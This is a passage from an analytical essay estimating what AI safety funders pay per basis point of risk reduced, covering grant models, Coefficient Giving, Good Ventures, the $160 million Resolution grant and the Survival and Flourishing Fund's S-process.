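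One reply is that companies now invest so much in AI for other reasons that safety work can hardly speed up its development. This is more persuasive for future grants than for past ones, and it does not resolve Karnofsky's worry about policy.

### Research years and researchers as units

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, avoided guessing the effect on risk by measuring research instead. In 2023 it modelled programmes that bring people into the field, using a unit called the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. According to *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, one QARY is a year of full-time work in the present by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, at peak productivity. The scientist works on something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which aims to make models resist inputs designed to fool them. For each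 participant,

QARYs = role × ability × the total over 60 years of (time on research × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI).

A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of one. Research loses 20% of its value for each year of delay. A programme's benefit is the number of quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) its participants produce minus the number they would have produced without it.

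In the simplest example, a $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates who each have a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. Each would work for 58 years on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. With no discounting, that is 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student, or 58 per $1 million. The actual estimates include all the adjustments:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
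|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Workshop at a machine-learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at the same conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| One talented scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
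| One talented PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The last column agrees with the others apart from rounding. A scientist can produce 84 QARYs in one year because the model sets that scientist's ability at ten times the average and the research topic's relevance at ten times that of adversarial robustness. Multiplying these gives 100, which discounting and productivity reduce to 84. A reader of the published code found every ability setting at one and asked where the factor of ten came from. The social event is so cost-effective because it costs about $15 a head and the Center assumed that it would slightly change what the researchers who attended worked on for years afterwards. The Center warned that social events are hard to scale up.

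Funders can rank programmes by QARYs per dollar without knowing how much risk a QARY removes. Undergraduate stipends produce twice as many QARYs per dollar as the talented scientist, so if every QARY reduces risk equally, they cost half as much per basis point. But the ranking depends on the weights. The Center found that choosing between two plausible views of which topics are relevant could change a programme's result a thousandfold. Funders also can't use QARYs to compare research with policy work, because lobbyists and officials produce none.

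It also cannot show whether even the best programme is worth funding. Zhang was comfortable paying $100 million per basis point, which would buy 200 years of the talented scientist's work. The Center did not estimate whether those 200 years would remove at least one basis point, as they must to meet Zhang's price.

Holton and Yagudin used a simpler unit, the new researcher, to assess AI Safety Camp, which introduces people to safety research through short group projects. The camp's organisers paid $10,000 for the assessment, and Arb's directors had attended the camp. Of 101 participants in three past camps, 21 later published work on AI for the first time. Holton and Yagudin excluded those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields and counted eight who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

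From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of participants become researchers because of the camp. With 100 participants and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, a new researcher costs between $6,000 and $60,000, and their middle estimates are $12,000 and $30,000. The conversion rate is based on only eight people. Their survey gives a lower limit for that rate. Only 24 of 249 past participants replied, and four of them called the camp pivotal. If it was pivotal for nobody else, the rate is 1.6% and a new researcher costs $37,000 to $187,000.

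Recruiting a researcher is also much cheaper than employing one. If a researcher recruited for $30,000 goes on to avert 10 microdooms, a funder who pays only for the recruitment pays $300,000 per basis point, while a funder who also pays for the $1 million career pays about $10 million per basis point.

In the comments, one of the evaluators converted the camp's results into QARYs and first got 333 per $1 million. The estimate fell to about 75 after the evaluator discounted future work and counted only the half of recruits expected to become scientists. The 75 isn't fairly comparable with the talented scientist's 170 because it assumes average ability and an ordinary topic. If the recruits worked on the scientist's more relevant topic, the estimate would rise to 750.

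### Gan's model of safety compute

Money can also buy computing power for safety research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models an AI company that uses 50% of its compute to make its models more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. The model covers the 18 months between an AI that automates coding and one that outperforms the best human experts. In the model, humanity has a 75% chance of permanently losing control of AI during that time if nothing changes.

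The danger at any moment is a function of the AI's capability and how fast it is improving, multiplied by e⁻ˢ, where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the danger from then on. In the starting case, half of the learning happens without dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute that goes to safety. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

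Gan then moves compute from customers to safety. Raising safety's share of compute to 14.8% throughout the period lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. A plan that starts with more than a third of compute on safety and returns to 5% by the halfway point in capability lowers it to 51%, with the same total loss to customers. This plan works better because knowledge gained early protects against all the later danger, and because customers lose less while compute is scarce and the models are weaker. If the starting probability is 25%, the same plan lowers it to 14%.

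Whether the risk starts at 75% or 25%, customers lose 11.5% of the value of their services over the 18 months, or about 2.1 months' worth. Starting from 75%, the plan reduces the risk by about 2,400 basis points, so customers lose about 38 minutes' worth of service per basis point. Starting from 25%, it reduces the risk by about 1,120 basis points, so they lose 81 minutes' worth per basis point.

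That is difficult to convert into dollars because the model contains no prices. Gan measures the value of services with an index that rises with the square root of the compute customers receive. With a constant safety share of 14.8%, customers lose 22% of their compute but only 11.5% of this value. The company's revenue loss would depend on how much it raised prices as supply fell.

A rough alternative is to count what the company pays for the compute. Gan reports that Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. If the 18 months began at that rate and spending doubled every six months, as compute does in the model, the total would be about $112 billion. The extra safety compute under the constant plan would cost $11 billion and remove 1,730 basis points of risk, or $6.3 million per basis point. If the initial risk were 25%, the price would be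 about $13 million per basis point. Anthropic's spending was a quarter as high a year earlier, so the price depends greatly on when the period begins. The estimate also assumes that changes at one company are enough. If rivals were equally dangerous, they would have to make the same sacrifice.

The productivity of safety research in the model also comes from a judgement. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested that stricter safety rules could lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan treated this as the effect of a 12-month pause and chose the productivity to match. According to the companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), nobody has measured that productivity. If the pause lowered the probability only to 60%, under Gan's equations the constant plan would remove about 730 basis points instead of 1,730, and the price would rise from $6.3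 million to $15 million.

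## Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures

Coefficient Giving recommends grants, but most of the money belongs to Good Ventures, which has no staff. In the Stanford PACS interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Coefficient's chair, Cari Tuna, described its research as shared infrastructure for any donor with similar principles. In 2025 Coefficient directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, across all its causes, and by that October it was advising over 20 individual donors on AI safety.

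Two foundations may pay different prices for reducing risk because they disagree about how large the risk is or how much a project would reduce it. Coefficient makes these estimates for all the donors it advises, so such disagreement can't explain any difference it finds between the prices they face. In October 2025, it reported a two- to fivefold gap between the grants it could offer outside donors and Good Ventures' marginal grants. For example, if Good Ventures paid $200 million per basis point at the margin, outside donors would pay $40 million to $100 million.

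### Why outside donors can pay less

Some of this difference would exist even if every project were open to every donor. A newcomer with $1 million can choose the best project that still needs money, while Good Ventures spends hundreds of millions and has to fund less promising projects too. If outside donors gave enough, they would fully fund the best projects available to them and their advantage would shrink.

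Why hasn't Good Ventures already funded the better projects? One reason Coefficient Giving offers is that Good Ventures declines some projects Coefficient considers outstanding. In comments on *An update from Good Ventures*, a notice that the foundation was leaving several small fields, Moskovitz described attention, anxiety and reputation as burdens on top of the money. We can work out a minimum size for those burdens from a refusal. Suppose Good Ventures would pay up to $200 million per basis point of risk removed, and declines a $10 million project that would remove 0.2 basis points. By its own standard the reduction is worth $40 million, so it must consider the burdens at least as bad as losing $30 million. A donor who doesn't bear them could buy the same reduction for $50 million per basis point.

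A donor's identity can also change what a grant achieves. Coefficient argues that right-of-centre policy groups benefit from recognisably right-of-centre funders, and that groups working on European policy benefit from European ones. A legislator may discount advice from a group that depends on a Californian billionaire. In that case, f (the fraction of the risk that the grant removes) depends on the donor as well as the project, and Good Ventures could not get the same result by offering more money.

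The limits that many top grantees set on any one donor's share also favour outsiders. Imagine a group that accepts at most half its budget from Good Ventures. Other donors give it $3 million, so Good Ventures can also give $3 million, even if it would like to give $6 million. When a new donor adds $1 million, Good Ventures can add another $1 million, and the group's budget rises from $6 million to $8 million. More generally, if c is the largest share the group will accept from Good Ventures, each outside dollar makes room for

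c ÷ (1 − c) dollars from Good Ventures.

Once Good Ventures reaches its limit on the share of a grantee's funding it will provide, each outside dollar lets it give more. With a limit of one half it can give another $1, and with a limit of one third, another 50 cents. If Good Ventures is still below the limit, or doesn't want to give more, an outside dollar doesn't increase its giving. Coefficient has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find other donors.

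A match of this kind is worth less than it appears, because Good Ventures would otherwise have spent its dollar on something else. Let v be the amount of good a dollar does at the group with the limit, compared with a dollar spent on Good Ventures' marginal grant. The outside dollar adds v. The dollar it releases also adds v, but takes 1 away from the marginal grant. The total effect is

v + (v − 1) = 2v − 1.

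If v is 1, the total is 1, and the outside donor gains nothing from the match. For the match alone to make an outside dollar two to five times as effective, v would have to be between 1.5 and 3. The limit therefore only increases an advantage the project already has. The calculation also gives the outside donor all the credit for moving Good Ventures' dollar, so Good Ventures can't also count the effect of that dollar.

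Large groups need a lot of outside money to satisfy such a limit. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, secured over $30 million in 2025 from supporters including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). To keep Good Ventures below half of its funding, a group of that size would need more than $15 million from other funders.

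Coefficient's remaining arguments are good reasons to give to AI safety, but they don't explain why outside donors should get better prices through Coefficient. It says one dominant funder will have blind spots, and that it was glad the independent AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was supporting technical research before Coefficient expanded its own support. This favours using a different adviser, since Coefficient can't recommend projects it has overlooked. It also says the whole field is underfunded, noting that philanthropists gave $9 billion to $15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, roughly 20 times what it estimates they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. A shortage of money would make every dollar more effective, including Good Ventures' own.

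Coefficient published no calculation to support its claim of two to five times, which it made in an appeal to people who could give at least $250,000 a year. The claim also compares outside opportunities with a margin that has probably changed since, because Good Ventures has greatly increased its AI giving.

### Staff time as a second limit

While recruiting grantmakers in May 2026, Coefficient expected to direct about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money to AI grants that year. It warned that for each grantmaker it failed to hire, millions of dollars would usually go unspent for another year. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million.

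When a funder runs out of staff time before money, its marginal grant costs less per basis point than the most it would pay. Suppose a funder would pay up to $400 million per basis point and has found four projects, which cost $50 million, $100 million, $200 million and $400 million per basis point. Each needs a $20 million grant and takes a grantmaker three months to investigate. In six months, one grantmaker can approve the two cheapest, so the marginal grant costs $100 million per basis point. An outsider who took that as the most the funder would pay would be too low by a factor of four. With a second grantmaker, the funder could approve all four, and its marginal price would rise to $400 million per basis point without any change in its beliefs or values.

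The same example shows why Coefficient is eager to hire. A recruit who directs $30 million in grants in a year, at $100 million per basis point, removes 0.3 basis points of risk, which this funder values at $120 million. Subtracting the cost of the grants leaves $90 million as the value of the recruit's work that year. The loss from leaving the post empty is smaller if the money can go to equally good projects a year later, but it may not be smaller if powerful AI arrives first.

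A shortage of staff also favours large grants. Suppose the same funder has time to investigate only one of two projects. The larger costs $100 million and removes 0.5 basis points of risk, at $200 million per basis point. The smaller costs $5 million and removes 0.1 basis points, at $50 million per basis point. Valued at $400 million per basis point, the larger project is worth $200 million, which is $100 million more than it costs, while the smaller is worth $40 million, which is $35 million more than it costs. The funder should choose the larger project, although it pays four times as much for each basis point. Anyone who compared the grant with the refusal might wrongly conclude that the funder was careless about price, because they would not see that staff time limited its choice.

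Coefficient's technical AI safety team made more than 200 grants in 2025, worth $157 million in total, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The average grant was therefore less than $800,000. The July 2026 grant to Resolution alone exceeded the 2025 total. Most of Coefficient's grants above $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

Coefficient Giving has cut the time its staff spend on each grant. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Coefficient took 12 days from its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to approve an initial $10 million for the institute he leads, which will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Faster approvals let each grantmaker do more, but they leave less time to estimate how much a grant will reduce risk.

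Setting up new organisations takes much more work per dollar granted. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, wrote in the letter that many of its best grants required staff to recruit a founder or practically build the organisation themselves. Once there was something to fund, the grant was "far above our bar". Coefficient therefore paid a much lower price than the highest it would have accepted, and the difference partly made up for the staff's time. Such a grant puts only a very loose lower bound on that highest price.

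In 2019, Coefficient gave $250,000 to a side project of some students affiliated with a Stanford initiative. This small grant started MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts of about 100 people a year, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The grant looks cheap in hindsight, but Berger wrote that many of Coefficient's most important grantees did not look exceptional at first, so the people who approved it could not have known how cheap it would turn out to be.

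### The 2026 budget

Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. Manifund's total for 2025 is higher, at $409 million, perhaps because it includes more policy grants. In March, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because Coefficient would rather build organisations that could absorb more money later. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that Coefficient was on track to give $2 billion across all causes in 2026.

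Several things changed at once, and they affect the price differently. Coefficient's AI staff now think that transformative AI could arrive within a few years, which makes prompt work more valuable and delayed work less valuable. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that Good Ventures' available assets had risen by roughly 50% since the end of 2023, which should raise the most it will pay. Coefficient also wants grantees to hire and plan early for the new donors it expects, so some of its grants may look expensive now.

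Coefficient publishes a funding bar for global health but not for AI. In July 2026 it halved the bar from about 2,000x to 1,000x, where 1,000x means that each dollar does as much good as giving $1,000 to a person who earns $50,000 a year. This raised the most it will pay for a year of healthy life from $50 to $100. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that it made the change mainly because it expected more money to be available in future, not because it had decided that health was worth twice as much.

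Coefficient raised its allocation to GiveWell at the same time, partly to bring the two organisations' bars closer together. It reasoned that if the bars differed, it could do more good with the same money by moving some to the organisation with the higher bar. The same reasoning would apply to AI safety funders, but none can use it without comparable estimates. Tuna's account of Coefficient's methods suggests why such estimates are scarce. Coefficient hires expert grantmakers, trusts their judgement, and accepts that it will constantly make decisions it can't yet fully defend.

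The supply of AI projects grew along with the budget, so the health bar doesn't show how the price of AI safety changed. Berger wrote that more capable models had made experimental safety research more tractable, leaving money and talent as the main limits on progress. Coefficient has asked existing grantees to plan bigger budgets, including for computing power and higher salaries. Redwood Research, which develops ways to control AI systems even if they try to evade those controls, received $36 million in November 2025. Coefficient's staff have since recommended more than $70 million for it over two years.

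Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, is receiving $68 million over three years, more than double Coefficient's support over the previous four years, and plans to roughly triple its capacity. If tripling an organisation's budget only doubles its effect on risk, the added money costs twice as much per basis point as the original money. Renewals on this scale save staff time, but they may well raise the marginal price of reducing risk.

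Berger told Smith that safety infrastructure such as Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". If this is right, philanthropic donors together can take credit for nearly all of Redwood's effect, though no single donor necessarily can.

### The $160 million grant to Resolution

Resolution is a nonprofit founded in June 2026 by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a small nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn. Geoffrey Irving, its co-founder and chief scientist, was previously the institute's chief scientist. Resolution aims to use mathematics and carefully chosen experiments to find principled reasons to expect that a superintelligent AI will be aligned, and to find them before anyone trains one. It hopes to automate much of the research and to employ 40 to 80 people within two years.

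Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* gives the terms of the grant, which Pirate Wires (2026) reported in July. The base of $108 million has no stated conditions and includes a small budget for grants to other groups. The remaining $52 million depends on successful hiring and the need for computing power. Coefficient is initially the only funder. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

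Neither Resolution's announcement nor Coefficient's account of its 2026 giving includes an estimate of the risk reduction. It is possible, however, to calculate the reduction that would justify the grant at a given price. The calculation divides the cost by the price per basis point:

| Highest acceptable price per basis point | Reduction needed for $160 million | Reduction needed for the $108 million base |
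|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 16 basis points | 10.8 basis points |
| $100 million | 1.6 basis points | 1.08 basis points |
| $1 billion | 0.16 basis points | 0.108 basis points |
| $20 billion | 0.008 basis points | 0.0054 basis points |

The $10 million row uses the price from the simplest microdooms model, and the $20 billion row uses Cotra's cautious 2021 estimate for the foundation's last dollar. Most stated funding bars fall between the two middle rows. If the total risk is 10%, a funder willing to pay $100 million per basis point has to believe that Resolution will remove about 1/600 of that risk. At $10 million per basis point, Resolution would have to remove about 1/60, which is a lot to expect from one organisation.

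These are expected reductions, so a small chance of a large reduction is enough to meet them. If success would lower the risk by one percentage point and failure would leave it unchanged, the grant would need a 16% chance of success at $10 million per basis point, 1.6% at $100 million, and 0.16% at $1 billion. This fits Resolution's description of its work as a portfolio of bets that could all fail. Irving told 80,000 Hours that "Everything here is a bank shot", but also that important results from even one research area could justify the whole organisation.

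The research will reduce risk only if Resolution finds something important before superintelligence arrives, which Irving expects in two to three years, and AI companies then use the result or governments act on it. A funder might put the chance of an important result in time at 20% and the chance that anyone acts on it at 20%, and expect that action to cut a 10% risk by a tenth, or 100 basis points. The expected reduction would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 4 basis points, at $40 million per basis point. If another funder halved all three guesses, the expected reduction would fall to half a basis point and the price would rise to $320 million per basis point. These inputs are hypothetical, but two reasonable people could easily place the same grant on opposite sides of a bar of $100 million per basis point.

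Resolution hopes to find both working methods of alignment and obstacles that show why alignment is hard. Irving wants it to publicise the obstacles as readily as the successes. Discovering such an obstacle could persuade companies or governments to slow down. An estimate that counts only solutions would omit this benefit and overstate the price of reducing risk.

The founders would have worked on alignment anyway, so the grant should get credit only for what it adds. Irving and the others from the institute left a government team that had run a research fund of about £30 million. Resolution acknowledges that experienced researchers are scarce and that its hiring may worsen the shortage for other new organisations. But it argues that people who now share ideas every few months will make faster progress when they work together every day. Coefficient is paying for this extra speed, the computing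 power and any new recruits.

The condition on the last $52 million protects Coefficient from paying for staff and computers that Resolution can't use, but it doesn't depend on whether the research succeeds. If Resolution meets the condition, the extra money must reduce risk by a further 0.52 basis points to be worth a price of $100 million per basis point. If Resolution has an even chance of meeting it, the grant's expected cost is $134 million, and the reduction needed at $100 million per basis point falls from 1.6 to 1.34 basis points.

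Further costs could instead increase the amount of risk the effort has to remove. Before the grant, Resolution planned to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, and then at least ten times as much if it could show that many lines of automated research were succeeding. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it will reach this stage and spend another $1 billion. The expected cost of the whole effort is then $260 million, so it has to remove 2.6 basis points of risk to be worth funding at $100 million per basis point. If the main benefit comes only from the larger programme, the $160 million mostly pays to find out whether that programme is worth funding. Resolution is not confident that automation will work in time.

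Coefficient did give an expected result for a grant it announced in August 2026. It contributed $212 million and GiveWell $64 million to the Against Malaria Foundation for about 90 million bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. According to Coefficient Giving (2026), GiveWell estimates that the $276 million will avert roughly 67,000 deaths, or about $4,100 per death averted. At that price, averting the 800,000 expected deaths in a basis point of extinction risk would be worth $3.3 billion, close to Khorton's figure.

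By this standard, the grant to Resolution would save lives as cheaply as the nets if it reduced extinction risk by about 0.05 basis points. Counting future generations would make the required reduction even smaller. The comparison doesn't show how cost-effective an AI grant must be for Coefficient to fund it, because Coefficient tries to equalise marginal returns within its causes but only sometimes between them. The evidence for the two grants also differs greatly, since GiveWell can use trials and death rates to estimate what nets achieve, while the chance that Resolution succeeds is a judgement about research that nobody has done yet.

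### Earlier donors to Timaeus

Donors who supported Resolution's founders before Coefficient did may have paid a much lower price. Timaeus received its first $143,000 through Manifund in August 2023 and $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund later that year. Coefficient gave it $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the early donations like investments in a start-up. It assigns 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million, to Timaeus and divides this by the roughly $600,000 Timaeus raised in 2023, which gives the early donors a "return" of 53 times their money.

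If the risk reduction were proportional to these notional shares, and Coefficient paid $100 million per basis point, the donors of 2023 would have paid about $1.9 million per basis point. But the calculation measures how much money a later funder gave, which may not match how much risk the research removes. If Coefficient had given Resolution $320 million, the early donors' return would have doubled, even if the extra money achieved nothing.

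Manifund also picked Timaeus in hindsight, as possibly the best AI safety grant of 2023 by this measure. A donor in 2023 had to choose among many projects without knowing which would grow. Manifund estimates that the $143,000 it gave Timaeus would now be worth $7.6 million. It has spent $5.2 million on all such grants, so if every other grant were worth nothing, the whole set would have returned about 1.5 times the money, far less than 53 times.

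Early funding can still be good value if it lets a project start sooner. Timaeus's founder, Jesse Hoogland, said that Manifund's support let the research begin months earlier. Manifund complains that nonprofit funders often play "funder chicken", each waiting for another to pay to save its own money. When Good Ventures' share of funding is limited, outside donors who wait also delay the money Good Ventures would have added.

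## The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks its evaluators to estimate how much good each additional dollar given to each applicant would do. Most of the money it distributes comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) reports that 86% of that year's round went to AI. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, made much smaller grants, many of them to individuals, and chose them using a simple score. Neither fund published a price per basis point, but both described what they would fund next if they had more money.

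### How the S-process works

For each round, Tallinn picks a panel of evaluators called recommenders, with twelve in both 2024 and 2025. They read the applications and draw a curve for each applicant, showing how the value of another dollar falls as the applicant gets more money. In 2021, three numbers defined each curve: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bends in between. An algorithm then simulates the recommenders taking turns, each giving $1,000 to the applicant for whom another dollar is worth most according to that recommender's curves. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their curves before the final run.

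Suppose a recommender likes two applicants. The first dollar to applicant A is worth 10 points, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $500,000. The first dollar to applicant B is worth 6 points, and the value falls in the same way to zero at $600,000. The first $200,000 all goes to A, at which point another dollar to A is also worth 6 points. After that the algorithm funds both, keeping the value of the next dollar equal for each.

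The points have no fixed meaning. If this recommender awards one point for each basis point of risk that a billion dollars would remove, they convert into prices:

| Recommender's budget | To A | To B | Value of the next dollar | Price per basis point at the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 | 6 points | $167 million |
| $500,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | 4 points | $250 million |
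| $800,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 | 2 points | $500 million |

Suppose this recommender has $500,000, and a second has $300,000 and thinks A and B are worthless. The second prefers applicant C, for whom the first dollar is worth 5 points and the value of an additional dollar falls to zero at $500,000. C gets the whole $300,000, and its next dollar is worth 2 points. If the two recommenders use the same scale, one is paying up to $250 million per basis point and the other up to $500 million, in the same round and with the same donor's money.

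Tallinn can reduce this gap because he draws his own curves showing how much he values giving each recommender more money. If he trusted both equally, he would move $120,000 from the second to the first. Both would then stop at 3.2 points, or $313 million per basis point. But he can't easily tell whether one recommender's 4 points mean the same as another's.

A and B get money by design, even though one recommender sees no value in them. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the system favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone likes. Two recommenders publicly disowned one of that year's grants, $119,000 to the Charter Cities Institute.

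Applicants can also gain from these curves by asking for more. If A persuaded the recommender that it could use up to $1 million, its value after receiving $300,000 would be 7 points instead of 4, even if it did the same work with the first $300,000. The algorithm would then give A more and B less.

In the 2021 round, recommenders could also "hold" money for later rounds, so a grant had to be worth more than saving the money, as with Open Philanthropy's last dollar. Tallinn's budget can also grow. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* show that the 2024 round distributed $19.9 million after an estimate of $5 million to $15 million, and the 2025 round distributed $34.9 million after an estimate of $10 million to $20 million. With a fixed budget, a better set of applicants would have raised the bar for funding, and the extra money kept it from rising as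 far.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's bar for funding probably rose anyway. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer and three-time recommender for the fund, struggled to find enough worthy applicants in 2021. *The Big Nonprofits Post* (Mowshowitz, 2024) reports that the 2024 round had more than twice as many applications, and consistently better ones, while the money had only about doubled. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) reports that there were even more good applications in 2025 and that many groups were growing faster than the fund could support. A project that cleared the bar in 2021 might therefore have been rejected in 2025, even at the same price per basis point.

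### What the published results show

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes the amounts it recommends but not the curves behind them, although recommenders may publish their own. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) is the closest thing to a price schedule, listing how the algorithm would have allocated another $5 million or $15 million. The first column below comes from its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

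| Group | Recommended in 2025 | Extra from another $5 million | Extra from another $15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities | $548,000 | $220,000 | $1,210,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $772,000 | $90,000 | $840,000 |
| FAR.AI | $919,000 | $250,000 | $610,000 |
| Palisade Research | $1,133,000 | $40,000 | $460,000 |
| Timaeus | $276,000 | $100,000 | $450,000 |
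| MATS | $289,000 | $90,000 | $220,000 |

Another $15 million would have increased the round by 44%, but METR would have received more than three times as much. The value of each extra dollar to METR must have fallen slowly, staying close to the bar over more than $1 million of extra funding. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, shows the opposite pattern. It would have received $780,000 of the first extra $5 million but only $170,000 of the next $10 million.

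These amounts show the order in which the recommenders would fund things, but not what they would pay, because multiplying every number on every curve by ten would leave all the grants unchanged. The list is also less reliable than the grants. Tallinn's own curves covered only the first $5 million, so the fund extrapolated the rest, and recommenders had less reason to think hard about money they weren't going to spend.

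The 2025 grants also show how much recommenders disagree. Six were in the Main Track, three in a Freedom Track concerned with concentrations of power, and three in a Fairness Track, though all could fund any applicant. The algorithm simulated an average recommender, which used the mean of everyone's curves. Freedom Track recommenders provided 97% of the $1.6 million recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety groups, while the average recommender provided nothing. FAR.AI got almost three quarters of its $919,000 from the average recommender, which suggests moderate support from many people. A small contribution doesn't prove that a recommender thought little of a group, because another recommender may already have met the group's most valuable needs. But differences this large make it unlikely that the panel agreed on what MIRI's work costs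 per basis point.

About $9.7 million of the 2025 money consisted of pledges to match outside donations. The algorithm rated applicants higher if they accepted a pledge, because it also counted the effect of the outside money. As with Good Ventures' matches, counting that effect makes a grant look cheaper than it is, unless the outside money would otherwise have achieved nothing.

### Groups without access to Good Ventures

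Benjamin Todd was a Main Track recommender in 2024, when Good Ventures provided more than half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety. Todd, in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, listed the kinds of work that it had stopped funding, or was not funding fully:

| Category | Example or detail | Why Good Ventures' money was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Republican-leaning think tanks | Foundation for American Innovation | Good Ventures stopped funding many of them |
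| Issues beyond alignment | Digital sentience, regulation of explosive growth | Good Ventures stopped |
| The rationality community | MIRI; Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong | Good Ventures stopped |
| Outreach to high-school students | Non-trivial | Good Ventures stopped |
| Think tanks outside the United States | Probably more than 20 groups | Many don't want to appear influenced by an American funder |
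| Technical safety nonprofits | FAR.AI | Partly funded; Open Philanthropy had trouble hiring staff |
| Political campaigns | | Foundations can't contribute to them |
| Groups below the funding bar | Most work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goals and decisions | Open Philanthropy judged them less cost-effective |
| Nuclear security | | Less cost-effective than AI work on average |

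Todd guessed that many of these groups could get only about 25% of the philanthropic money available, and estimated that they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the 2024 round. If Good Ventures would pay up to $300 million to remove one basis point of risk, such a group would have to remove one for $100 million to $200 million to get funded. Todd published no calculation, but had spent the round comparing these groups for a funder that could support most of them. Todd's 1.5-to-3 range overlaps with the two- to fivefold advantage that Coefficient claimed for outside donors a year later.

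For most of these categories, the gap doesn't depend on a disagreement about risk. A foundation can't give to a political campaign however cheaply the campaign would reduce risk, and a European think tank that refuses American money would refuse any amount of it. The exception is agent foundations research. If Open Philanthropy was right that most of it achieves little, funding the groups that do it only looks like a cheap way to reduce risk.

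The fund's total recommendations for Lightcone, MIRI and the Foundation for American Innovation rose from $1.1 million in 2024 to $3.7 million in 2025, while the whole round grew by about 80%. This should have narrowed the gap, unless the groups' good uses for money grew just as fast. Most of MIRI's share was a matching pledge, which depended on other donors giving too.

For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million, including up to $12 million through separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Moskovitz is also contributing to Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform that uses the S-process. Lightcone is one of the groups that Good Ventures stopped funding, so some of Moskovitz's money may again reach work that the foundation avoids.

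### Quick grants and slow grants

In May 2026, Coefficient Giving said that money would go unspent if it couldn't hire more grantmakers. Scott Alexander, a blogger who had been a recommender alongside Todd, asked how that could be true. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two, some without long experience in AI safety, to direct millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. Alexander argued that either this works and Coefficient could do the same, or it does harm and the fund should stop. Alexander named five organisations that could absorb an extra $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI.

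Luke Muehlhauser, who leads a grantmaking team at Coefficient, gave four reasons why a group might need money even if Coefficient thinks it is doing well:

- The group wants a wider range of funders, and other donors' money is scarcer than Coefficient's.
- More money would do some good, but not enough to clear Coefficient's bar.
- The group has found new uses for money since its last grant, and Coefficient can't investigate every grantee again every few months.
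- The group is waiting for Coefficient to consider a renewal or a larger grant, but nobody has time to do it soon.

When a fund makes a grant that Coefficient didn't, this implies that the two would pay different prices only if the grant failed to clear Coefficient's bar. Suppose both agree that MATS's next $1 million would reduce risk at a price of $300 million per basis point, and Coefficient will pay at most $200 million per basis point. If the fund makes the grant, its highest price must be at least 1.5 times Coefficient's. But if Coefficient held back because the group wanted other donors, or because it hadn't had time to evaluate the grant, that isn't evidence that it would pay less.

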